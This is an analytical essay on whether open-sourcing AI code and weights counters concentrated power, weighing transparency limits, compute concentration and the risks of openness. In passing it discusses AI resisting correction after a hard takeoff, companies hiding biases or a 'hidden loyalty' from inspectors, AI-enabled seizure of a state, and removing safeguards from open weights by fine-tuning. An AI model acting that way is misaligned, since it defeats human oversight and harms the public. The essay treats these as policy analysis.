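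The reading rate comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009), which analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. It found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco and advises against going above 400 to 500 lines an hour. The maker of a commercial review tool did that analysis, using data from the tool.

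| What someone reads | Lines per hour | Hours | Working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million lines (the round figure) | 200 | 200,000 | 100 |
| Every line in every file (43.2 million) | 200 | 216,000 | 108 |
| Lines of code only (32.4 million) | 200 | 162,000 | 81 |
| Lines of code only (32.4 million) | 500 | 64,800 | 32 |

Even 81 years is optimistic in some ways. AgileConnection advises reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes because concentration drops. A reader who did two 90-minute sessions a day, 250 days a year, would read for 750 hours a year and need 216 years to finish. The kernel would also keep growing. It gained about 563,000 lines, including comments and blanks, between version 7.1 and the version that sk measured, and those lines alone would take 1.4 working years to read. The reader would also miss many defects, since Kemerer and Paulk's reviewers found only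 "more than half" of those in their code.

Hardly anyone needs to read the whole kernel, though, because most of it supports particular pieces of hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics processors, for example, has about 6.35 million lines, some of them machine-generated, and anyone without one of these processors can skip them.

The calculation also assumes a single reader. More than 2,000 developers contributed to Linux 7.1. If 2,000 people divided the code equally, each would have 81 hours of reading, or about two weeks' work. So the calculation is a good argument against expecting one citizen to read Linux, but not against expecting a large community to do it. But the work of checking how parts interact is much harder to divide. In the hospital example, the person who reads the rounding code and the person who reads the code for infants' doses might never speak to each other.

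AI models can also read code, and far faster than people can, so the 81 years matter much less than they would have when Hibbard wrote. But getting a result quickly doesn't mean that people understand the code. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) studied programmers who used GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, on existing programs, and found that they performed better but didn't understand the code any better. People who rely on one AI model to inspect another also need some reason to trust the inspecting model.

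### Short programs with very large models

The code of a language model can be short. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has about 300 lines that define a model and about 300 more that train it. A programmer reading carefully, at 200 lines an hour, could finish it in three hours. (It relies on a large library for the arithmetic, but other models use the same library.) She could then use nanoGPT to run GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, or about 200,000 for every line of nanoGPT.

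One line of the program, for example, creates a table of weights with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 2.36 million numbers. Each of the model's 12 layers has a table like this. The line sets the table's size but doesn't determine what the numbers will be after training.

The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.56 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many. The programmer can run it without writing any new code, by changing three settings (the number of layers, their width, and the number of "attention heads", which combine information from different words) and loading a different file of weights.

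Counting lines of code therefore gives almost no indication of how hard a model is to understand. Someone who looked at one weight per second for 2,000 hours a year would need 17 years to view all the weights of the smallest GPT-2 and about 390,000 years to view the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3. They would still learn very little, because a single weight rarely means anything on its own.

A much smaller example shows how the same code can behave differently. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

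score = *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × district

Income is a number from 0 to 5. District is 1 for people who live in a certain part of the city and 0 for everyone else. The bank approves a loan if the score is above 2. Suppose an applicant from that district has an income of 3. If *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 0, she scores 3 and gets the loan. If *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is −5, she scores −2 and the bank turns her down. With the second pair of weights, nobody from her district can get a loan, because even an income of 5 gives a score of 0. An inspector who had only the formula and the approval rule couldn't tell a fair bank from one that excludes a whole district.

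With only two weights, anyone who saw them would spot the discrimination at once. A large network may have no single weight that represents the district. It might detect where an applicant lives from a street or school name, and the effect on the decision might be spread over thousands of weights. But people who have the weights can experiment on the model, so the argument from training is strongest against releases of code alone.

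Training code has a similar limitation, since a reader also needs the data to know what kind of model the code will produce. For example, a small model trained with nanoGPT on Shakespeare's plays writes imitation Shakespeare, but with web pages as training data, the same code produces a model that writes like the web.

### From disclosure to accountability

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, gave an influential account of these obstacles in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). She distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and governments, the public's lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning works at scale and how people reason. One of her examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might say they recognise an 8 by its two closed loops, but the network doesn't break the task into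 steps like that.

Publishing source code removes the secrecy around it. It doesn't teach anyone to program, though it gives programmers something to work on, and it does almost nothing about the mismatch between how the system computes and how people reason. Supporters and sceptics of openness can therefore both be right about the same release, if supporters mean that the company has stopped hiding its code and sceptics mean that nobody knows how the system reaches its decisions.

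Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. They accept the arguments from size and from training, but some of their reasons would hold even if everyone understood the code perfectly.

One problem with relying on published source code is that people can't tell whether that program made the decision about them. Another is that an official can use a correct program to get a corrupt result. Kroll and colleagues discuss the lottery that the American government uses to award some immigrant visas. Suppose an official wants a friend to win, and the friend has a 1% chance in each draw. The official could run the program repeatedly and announce only a draw that the friend wins. After 100 runs, the chance that the friend has won at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Nobody could detect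 the repeated runs by reading the code, because the program works correctly.

Testing the program doesn't fully solve the problem either. Outsiders can try only a limited number of inputs, and the program may do something unexpected with the next one. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result, also rules out any general method for always determining whether an arbitrary program has some interesting property, such as never leaking private data. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and engineers do write them for programs they designed for that purpose. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers should build in accountability from the start. Hibbard started from a similar lack of guarantees and concluded that as many people as possible should look for flaws.

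Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because a decision can be checked without publishing the program. Before the visa lottery, the government could publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides the rule and a secret random number, but the government can't change either later without being caught. Some of the randomness would have to come from outside, such as a public roll of dice, so that officials couldn't choose a number in advance to get the result they wanted. After the draw, a court could examine the committed rule and number. The government could also provide a zero-knowledge proof, which would let anyone verify that the result followed from that rule without seeing it.

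These methods would solve the problem of repeated draws, but they are a weaker substitute for openness when the concern is concentrated control of AI. A company could use them to prove that everyone received answers from the same model, but not that the model was free of a hidden loyalty, since a biased model can be applied consistently. Kroll and colleagues caution that a consistent rule isn't necessarily a good one. A company that wanted to abuse its position also wouldn't adopt the methods voluntarily, so someone would have to compel it. The claim that openness is "not necessary" is therefore true mainly where a regulator or court already has power over the company.

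In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object more broadly that people sometimes treat seeing a system as equivalent to knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Some of the ten limitations of transparency they discuss have nothing to do with technical skill. An organisation can hide the important facts among many disclosures, and exposure may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. Even if every voter understood exactly how a company's AI served its owner, they would still need a law, a court or another supplier to do anything about it.

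People also have to agree on what counts as a fault. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the research institute Data & Society notes that the Heartbleed flaw survived for more than two years in widely used public code even though everyone agreed about what the software was supposed to do. People agree much less about how an AI model should answer political questions, so two groups could study the same model carefully and still disagree about whether it was biased.

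### Trusted experts, narrow searches and the fear of being caught

Hibbard could reply that ordinary people don't need to understand the code as long as experts they trust do, just as they rely on accountants and engineers. This is a good answer to Burrell's point about the public's lack of skill. It also considerably weakens the reading-time calculation, because experts can divide up the work. If five reviewers each found half of the defects, independently of one another, together they would find about 97%. In practice the figure would be lower, because defects that are hard for one expert to see are often hard for the others too.

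If experts do the checking, a company could show them the code privately, as Krakovna's position allows. But if the code is published, the company doesn't choose the inspectors, which matters when the company itself is under suspicion. A government, its opponents and a foreign university can each appoint their own, and if one group keeps quiet, another can speak up. Publication still doesn't answer the argument from training, since an expert who reads 600 lines of nanoGPT knows no more than anyone else about what a particular set of weights will do.

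A second reply is that people can expose a particular abuse without understanding the whole system. Someone who suspects a word processor of sending documents to its maker can search for the places where the program uses the internet, and ignore its spelling checker and fonts. Kroll and colleagues agree that reading code can establish what kinds of data a program takes in and where it treats special cases differently. An investigation is more like this narrow search than like reading 32 million lines from start to finish, so the reply largely answers the complaint about time.

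Searching source code for hidden behavior works less well against a programmer who expects the search. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write code that secretly does something malicious, such as miscounting votes, but looks innocent to other programmers who read it. If people can do this for sport, that suggests a well-funded company could do it too, although it would have to keep the trick hidden from readers who have years to look.

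Narrow searches can also reveal useful information about neural networks. Developers often train a model by giving it a numerical reward for good answers, and the code may specify what earns the reward. If a company's code gave extra points for recommending its own products, a reader could find that instruction without examining any weights. Published training code therefore offers some protection against a careless abuser, but a careful one would put the preference into the training data and publish ordinary code.

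Kroll (2018) later argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. People choose what a system is for and decide whether it works well enough to use, and outsiders can examine those choices and their results. His argument is a useful warning against companies that use complexity as an excuse. But it doesn't show that source code is a good means of oversight, because much of the evidence he has in mind would come from design decisions, tests and outcomes.

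A third reply is that inspection can discourage abuse even if inspectors usually miss it. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about random tax audits, where people who cheat face an unknown risk of detection. Suppose a company could earn $50 million by secretly building in a preference for a sponsor, but would lose $2 billion if anyone found out. The scheme is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 2.5%, because 2.5% of $2 billion is $50 million. Readers can create a risk of that size without understanding most of the code, and perhaps without even reading it, as long as the company believes that somebody might.

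Deterrence is the best answer to the claim that hardly anyone reads published code, but it depends on the penalty as well as the risk of being caught. Someone who succeeds in using AI to seize a state may remove the courts that would have punished him, so he only has to fear discovery before he acts. Publication may also lead people to hide abuse where readers can't check, such as in unpublished training data. Fear of being caught also doesn't prevent accidental faults, like the rounding error in the hospital's software.

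## The case that power stays with the owners of computing power

Even someone who completely understood a published model would need machines to run it. Large models run on accelerators, processors specialised for neural-network arithmetic, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Some people therefore think that publishing models changes too little to prevent concentrated control, because the scarcest inputs stay with the same few owners.

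### Why Amodei thinks AI concentrates power

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in a post on X on 15 August 2026, in reply to the technology investor Gavin Baker. Baker had said on a podcast that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said so. According to 瓦砾村夫 (2026), in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, Baker then argued that society has two options: regulation that concentrates AI in a few chosen companies and politicians, or wide distribution. He preferred as many AIs as possible, to maximise the chance that one would share his values.

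Amodei called this a false choice. He thinks AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", regardless of regulation, mostly because of "the extreme implications of the scaling laws". In his view, open weights help somewhat but are far from enough, because they shift some of the concentration to whoever has the most compute and chips, which he says are roughly the leading AI companies and perhaps the hardware suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports this as a claim about economic power and the compute needed to train and serve models, but Amodei writes about power in general. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, his colleague Sholto Douglas made the same point in the exchange, saying that even fully open models don't solve inequality if a few well-funded laboratories hold the compute.

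Researchers have found that a model's error falls predictably but slowly as its developers use more compute for training. These patterns are called scaling laws. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a tenth, a developer that has spent $100 million on training would have to spend $1 billion for the next cut and $10 billion for the one after that. Publishing the $1 billion model would make it available to everyone, but hardly anyone could afford the $10 billion to train its successor.

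In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, compares today's AI with the mainframes of the 1960s, which were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM. Hobbyists in California thought computers could spread power instead, and they succeeded because the machines became small and cheap enough to own. AI systems, by contrast, are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. Barak worries that the few parties who can afford them might capture all the economic value they generate.

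The comparison is useful because the hobbyists mainly lacked hardware. A free copy of IBM's software wouldn't have done much for someone without a mainframe. But Barak doesn't think concentration is inevitable. He accepts that more computing produces more intelligence and argues that legislators and institutions can still decide who controls it. He also lists America's weakness in open-weight models among the trends that worry him, so he evidently thinks publication does some good.

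### How openness can help the largest firms

Critics of the big technology companies make a harsher version of this argument. In *Open (for Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that people have applied the promises of open source software to AI, where they don't fit. AI systems need "specialized and costly resources" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023), and a few large companies have most of them.

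On this view, openness can even strengthen those companies. A start-up that downloads a free model will probably rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run it. It will probably also use PyTorch or TensorFlow, free software libraries for building neural networks that Meta and Google created. When outsiders improve these libraries or build models with them, their work fits easily into Meta's and Google's own systems. A start-up also has to find customers, while a company with billions of users can collect data from them and offer them all a new assistant at once, even if both have the same model.

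Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, adds in a thread on social media that large companies can also pay for talent. Academics either pay full price for computing, which they can't afford at this scale, or get it cheaply by tying themselves to a company. This is a problem for inspection as well as competition, because the experts the public is supposed to trust may depend on the company they are inspecting.

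Widder, Whittaker and West show convincingly that large firms can profit from openness. But these firms wouldn't necessarily be weaker if nobody published models, because a start-up would then have to pay them for the model as well as the servers. Widder, Whittaker and West accept that openness lets others reuse and extend a model, and their firmest conclusion is that openness alone can't ensure competition.

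They also differ from Amodei about the cause. West told one reporter that anyone building AI at a meaningful scale depends on resources in a few firms. But she told another that "there are many different ways of building AI", some of which use less power, and that the industry settled on huge models while companies with cloud businesses dominated the laboratories (both quoted by the AI Now Institute). If she is right, the need for so much compute is partly the result of business choices, and public money for smaller systems could weaken the concentration. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the large scale for granted. He supports openness but thinks frontier AI is now too large for any single university, so he wants a shared research body with frontier-scale compute.

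### The same weights on unequal hardware

Suppose two organisations download the same model, and each running copy needs ten accelerators. The larger organisation has 100,000 accelerators and can run 10,000 copies at once, while the smaller has 100 and can run ten. Publication gives both the same model, but the larger organisation can run 1,000 times as many copies.

This ratio doesn't matter to a tenant who wants a model to check her rental agreement. She needs one copy for a few minutes, and it will work equally well on either organisation's machines. The ratio does matter for a private task where extra running time keeps improving the answer, as it might in the lawsuit between neighbours.

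Research is different because many copies can try many ideas at once. Suppose each copy tests one idea a week for a better battery, and one idea in 1,000 works. The smaller organisation, with 10 copies, has about a 1% chance of finding a good idea that week (1 − 0.999¹⁰), while the larger, with 10,000, can expect to find ten. The larger organisation's advantage shrinks when steps have to happen in order, since 10,000 copies still have to wait for a six-month battery test to finish.

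The ratio also matters for persuasion. If a copy holds one 20-minute conversation at a time, it can have 72 a day. At that rate, the larger organisation could talk to five million voters in a week, while the smaller one would need 19 years.

An attacker running 10,000 copies of an AI system could look for weaknesses in every hospital and power station in a country at the same time, while a defender running ten copies would have to choose which to protect. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's hope that people with capable AI will keep each other in check, because publishing a system can give everyone AI of the same quality without giving them the computing power to run enough copies to check anyone.

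### How a lead could grow

The hardware gap may be widening. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives estimates in an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each began the year with about 2 gigawatts of computing (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw) and will end it with more than 5. He thinks they are taking about 30% of the world's new compute this year and will take 40% to 50% next year. If the trend continues, he expects them to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. This is one analyst's extrapolation, and he lists several things that could interrupt it, including regulation and the cost of borrowing.

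He explains the trend by what each company can afford to pay. A megawatt of compute costs about $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company that serves a free model can cover the usual cost but can't charge much more, because competitors sell the same model. If Anthropic offers $25 million for a megawatt, that company will probably lose it. This is much like the loop of money and intelligence that Hibbard predicted in 2016.

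The stronger version of the argument adds the worry of Davidson and colleagues that AI will speed up AI research and turn a modest lead into a large one. A simple formula shows how this could work. Let *x* stand for how advanced a developer's technology is, and suppose that each year

*x*(next year) = *x* × (1 + 0.2 × *x* × compute)

The *x* inside the brackets represents AI's help with research, because better technology makes the growth faster. The follower starts with *x* = 1 and one unit of compute. The leader starts 10% ahead, at 1.1.

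| Leader's advantage | Equal compute, nothing published | Leader has twice the compute, nothing published | Leader has twice the compute and publishes its newest model at the start of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 12% | 32% | 18% |
| After two years | 14% | 74% | 24% |
| After three years | 18% | 173% | 34% |

The leader's advantage grows slowly if both sides have equal compute, but becomes enormous if the leader has twice as much. Publication helps the follower a great deal in the second case, because it can start each year from the leader's newest model, but the gap that opens during the year is still wider each time. The follower also depends on the leader continuing to publish its newest model, which the leader has less reason to do as secrecy becomes more valuable. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, suggests that AI might make three to six years' progress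 in one year. At that speed, a company that kept a model to itself for six months would be 18 months to three years ahead of the public, measured by today's pace.

I invented the numbers in the formula, and they rest on assumptions that might be false.

This argument holds only if AI does a large part of the research and extra compute produces more progress. Improvements also must not become harder to find so quickly that they cancel out AI's help. (Without the *x* inside the brackets, a leader with equal compute would stay exactly 10% ahead.) Rivals must be unable to copy the leader's discoveries, and both governments and the company's own safety staff must be unable to stop the work for long.

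Some of these assumptions don't fit the evidence so far. Dylan Patel says that the leading Chinese laboratories, apart from ByteDance's, have 100 to 200 megawatts each, yet their models are not far behind those of American companies with several gigawatts. One reason is that even Anthropic's main training run for its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts and lasted about two months. He expects compute to matter more once AI does more of the research. Safety concerns have also interrupted the leaders. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Kahn reports, while developers of open models in China carried on.

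### Cheap copies, rival suppliers and a limit on prices

Most people want only to use a model, and training one costs far more. The research institute Chatham House argued in 2024 that creating a new model is prohibitively expensive but smaller companies can often afford to fine-tune and develop an existing one. Dylan Patel says that anyone can now get a rack of Nvidia's processors, download the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi, install free software and sell access for more than they spend on computing. Amodei wrote in July that open models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them", according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

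This is a good answer for the tenant and for most businesses, but it doesn't remove the advantage of scale. If one copy costs $20 an hour to run, a small firm can easily afford it, but running 10,000 copies all year would cost about $1.75 billion.

Several companies also rent out hardware, so users can move their copy of a model from one supplier to another. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is funding new cloud companies to "engineer a multipolar world", according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, another interview with Dylan Patel. Competition between suppliers protects small customers from any one of them, as long as the largest buyers don't take all the capacity. Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027, because builders usually need a customer's commitment before they can borrow, which would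 leave room for other buyers. But Chatham House, which supports openness, concedes that customers of AI services indirectly pay an even smaller group of cloud companies.

A published model also limits what the owner of a better one can charge. Suppose a closed model does a job worth $10 to a customer, and an open model produces a worse result that is worth $8 to her and costs $1. The customer gains $7 by using the open model, so she won't pay more than $3 for the closed one. If the open model's result were worth only $3, she would pay up to $8. The owner can therefore charge more when the release lag is longer.

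The best reply to the compute argument is that if open models force Anthropic and OpenAI to charge less, those companies earn less from each megawatt and can't outbid everyone else for compute so easily. Patel agrees that their revenue per megawatt can stall or fall when other models become competitive. But he expects both companies to use a growing share of their compute for their own research. Competing products can limit what the companies charge customers, but not the advantage they get from that research.

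### Who gains from each argument

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an obvious interest in the claim that open weights aren't enough. Google and OpenAI also depend on selling such access, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, but both signed the letter in favour of open weights. Amodei's proposed remedy is regulation that constrains the leading companies more than smaller ones. For example, he says that SB 53, a Californian law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks Anthropic really wants rules that only it can easily follow.

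If power depends on computing power, access to chips also matters. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors and cost Nvidia a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*. Baker, on the other side, was an early investor in SpaceX, which owns data centres and develops its own models.

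Some people's views don't match their employer's commercial interests. Barak works for OpenAI and argues against leaving advanced AI to a few laboratories, and Whittaker's criticism applies to Anthropic's suppliers as much as to Meta. Nvidia has its own reason to want many customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic end up buying most of the world's compute, they can bargain hard over prices. Both are already seeking alternatives to Nvidia, with OpenAI designing its own chips and Anthropic buying Google's.

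## The case that spreading control is dangerous or provokes new central control

People who stress the importance of computing hardware think publication spreads too little power. Other critics worry about what happens if it does spread power widely. When many people hold a dangerous technology, everyone's safety depends on how careful each of them is, and after a disaster the public may want a central authority to take the technology away.

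### The least careful party decides

Anyone who has an AI system's source code can check it for errors, but they can also run it. This would matter if nobody could reliably stop the system once it was running, because the original developer would no longer be the only one deciding when to finish testing. If five teams have the same code and think it needs 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months of testing, it will get six months, whatever the other four teams think. A sixth team could shorten that period but not lengthen it. The hastiest team may mean well and simply have made the most optimistic estimate.

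One alternative is to let trusted people study the code somewhere they can't copy it, much as Krakovna's position allows. Even then, spies and thieves would learn that there was something worth stealing. Supporters of openness reply that developers will race whether or not they share code, and that users can fork a published system (continue it independently) if its makers behave badly. But a fork mainly protects people from a bad supplier. If a stranger is running a dangerous version somewhere else, having a better version helps only if one AI can defend its owner against another.

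The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2015, days after OpenAI's launch. Alexander imagines an elite in 1920 that fears one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Its physicists discover a bomb design that anyone can build from car parts, but a slight mistake in building it would destroy half the world. The elite posts instructions to every household. This ends the risk of a monopoly, but everyone dies within a week.

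Alexander feared that publishing AI research would help a "Dr. Amoral", who simply wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral works faster than the careful "Dr. Good" because he skips the testing, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he loses if he publishes what he knows. OpenAI's founders had discussed what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their work, but Alexander thought this was the wrong worry, because a villain who could control a superintelligence would at least have solved the problem of controlling one.

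The danger is greatest if AI improves very suddenly, which Alexander calls a hard takeoff, and is difficult to control. He notes that Google Maps, despite a fairly simple job and years of refinement, still occasionally gives directions that lead off a cliff. Google can correct the program afterwards, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction.

Alexander accepts that openness could prevent abuse of power if progress were slow and control easy, but he thinks the benefit would be small because Microsoft once seemed unbeatable and then lost ground to Apple and Google, and governments can regulate a company or break it up. A company could overpower the government only if its AI advanced too quickly for officials to react, and in that case he wouldn't want to give malicious developers the research. He also thinks a world ruled by Google would be far less bad than human extinction.

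Few people would dispute that ranking, but the decision also depends on probabilities, which Alexander doesn't give. Suppose publication cut the chance of a permanent dictatorship by ten percentage points and raised the chance of extinction by a tenth of a point. Publishing would then be the better choice only for someone who considered extinction less than 100 times as bad as permanent dictatorship. Alexander also assumes that the government would want to stop the abuse, but in one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios the head of state seizes power.

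Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, took the risk seriously in a private email to Musk about OpenAI becoming less open (quoted in Willison, 2024). He reasoned that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. In his scenario, however, that person needs an "overwhelming amount of hardware", whereas anyone could build the bomb in Alexander's story.

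### How openness uses up the leader's lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the argument in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which the journal *Global Policy* accepted in 2017. He distinguishes the control problem (how to design AI that does what its designers intend) from the political problem (how to get the people who hold such AI to use it for the common good).

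If all developers publish their ideas and code immediately, only differences in data and computing power still separate the leader from the rest, so more developers end up close to the front. Bostrom supposes that a finished AI needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a nine-month lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would have to choose between doing that work and finishing first. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more serious competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

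Bostrom agrees with OpenAI's founders that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he is less sure that the overall result is good. A closer race also reduces the chance of what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, whether a dictatorship or a democratic world government. Some future technology, such as an engineered microorganism, might make attack cheap and defence very expensive. A world with many independent powers would then survive only as long as all of them refrained from attacking, while a singleton could prevent the attack.

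Hibbard and Zuckerberg want to avoid a single centre of power. Bostrom thinks humanity might need one, provided that it isn't a small group pursuing its own interests. His argument shows why global coordination could be valuable, but people who gave up a balance of power to get it couldn't be sure of avoiding control by such a group.

Openness can even make it easier for a small group to take control. In a simple model, which Bostrom calls too simple to be realistic, researchers must find *k* key ideas to build an advanced AI. If *n* people work together for *y* years, and each finds a given idea at a rate of *r* per year, their chance of finding all the ideas is

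(1 − e^(−*r* × *n* × *y*))^*k*

At a rate of one discovery in 50 years (*r* = 0.02), a lone researcher has about a 0.09% chance of finding three missing ideas within five years. A team of 20 has about a 65% chance, roughly 750 times as high. If other people have published two of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to 9.5% and the team's to 86%, only nine times as high. Twenty people working separately would then be as likely as the team to produce a winner. So if enough hardware is already available and only one idea is missing, openness makes it more likely that a few unknown people will succeed first.

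Bostrom expected openness to favour people and governments that are already rich and powerful if hardware is scarce. He thought control would still be fairly broad, because computing power was widely distributed and no company seemed likely to own most of it. His reasoning is much less reassuring if Dylan Patel's forecast for Anthropic and OpenAI is right.

Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check for our benefit. Competition among humans did little to help the other hominid species. If developers build on the same published code, their AIs may share a flaw and fail in the same way. A balance of power might also need a state strong enough to enforce the law among AIs. Without one, people could end up like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, hoping that whichever great power looked likely to win would protect them.

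His verdict depends on what a developer is open about:

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Risky close to advanced AI, less so earlier | The leader has less time for caution |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, unless too much else comes out with them | Outsiders can contribute, and every developer can use the results |
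| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Competitors who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |

Much of what Hibbard wanted the public to know, such as what an AI is for, belongs in the rows that Bostrom favors, and a company can disclose it without giving anyone the system. Bostrom also points out that a company that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to sharing power, which was a main reason for openness. Publishing code early and stopping later, roughly as OpenAI did, therefore doesn't provide that commitment, even if it avoids the risk in the first row.

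These verdicts also depend on his concern for humanity's long-term survival. He acknowledges that a closer race looks better to someone who cares mostly about people alive today, because it makes them more likely to get some share of the benefits.

### From leaked algorithms to downloaded weights

In a March 2016 reply to Alexander, Hibbard argues that a hard takeoff is unlikely because the first human-level AI will already use very large computing resources fairly efficiently, which leaves little room for a sudden jump. He also argues that an AI needs knowledge and has to interact with the world to acquire more. He draws an analogy with mammal brains, which vary ten-thousandfold in size while the number of steps between neurons stays at about 2.6, because neurons in bigger brains have more connections. If AI works similarly, each increase in size will require more wiring per neuron. It is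 hard to know how well the analogy applies to artificial networks, but the argument about computing resources doesn't depend on it.

Hibbard also asks how anyone would know that Dr. Good is good. Alexander's essay assumes that he is, but in reality the public has to choose between developers who all claim to be careful. This objection is stronger against secrecy than against limited access, since outside inspectors could check Dr. Good's claims without receiving a copy of his AI.

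Goertzel also replied, in *Transparent AGI* (2016) on the blog Multiverse According to Ben. He thought secrecy made sense if AGI depended on one simple trick and the people who knew it were trustworthy. But if AGI grew out of many components over several years, he expected employees to carry its secrets between companies. He also expected a diverse open community to build a more robust and beneficial system than a company with narrow commercial goals. He therefore compared the risk of bad people obtaining a good system with the risk of ordinary people mishandling a worse one. His case for openness holds only if openness produces better systems, and he offered Linux as an inexact precedent.

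In August 2026, Alexander explained what he had got wrong in 2015. He and other critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet", he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. His original essay described the last steps to superintelligence as changing a number in the code to simulate more neurons. On that assumption, anyone with a published system could become a frontier laboratory. He says people can now download a model and use it but can't improve on it. Here he concedes much of Hibbard's argument about resources.

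It is a little too strong to say that outsiders can't improve a published model. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. But adapting a model for programming falls far short of training a frontier model.

This changes the argument about the least careful party. Someone who downloads weights gets a system that its developer has already trained and run, so they are unlikely to be the first to start a superintelligence, though they can still remove the system's safeguards. Only the few developers with enough computing power can train something much more capable, and the least careful of them may also publish the result.

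### Weights that nobody can withdraw

In the statement that Anthropic published in late July 2026, Amodei points out that a company can close the account of a criminal who uses its closed model but cannot cut off one who runs a downloaded copy.

He nevertheless says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is more worried about authoritarian governments, and thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A ban on published weights would not prevent that kind of exclusive possession.

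Besides chip controls, Amodei wants governments to stop large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

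If a test shows that a closed model is good at planning cyberattacks, its owner can add filters and monitor users, but the publisher of an open model with the same result has to rely on safeguards that anyone can try to remove by fine-tuning. Alexander notes that Anthropic praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei hopes that research may make open weights safer. If it doesn't, the public could be limited to models below a certain level of capability, and only companies and governments would have better ones.

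That outcome would suit companies that sell closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Sacks suspects regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Hibbard had raised the same fear in his reply to Alexander, because he thought AI's complexity would make it an ideal case for capture.

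Supporters of openness have responded to concerns about misuse. Hibbard, who was already optimistic, argued in 2016 that governments could detect secret AI projects from the resources they use and their activity in the world. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers. Both arguments are partly convincing for cyberattacks. A defender running thousands of copies of a model can find weaknesses in its own software before an attacker does, although its staff still have to install the fixes.

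Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Suppose that designing a vaccine takes a month and testing, manufacturing and distributing it takes a year. A thousandfold advantage in computing power might let Zuckerberg's defenders design the vaccine in an hour, but people would still wait a year to get it.

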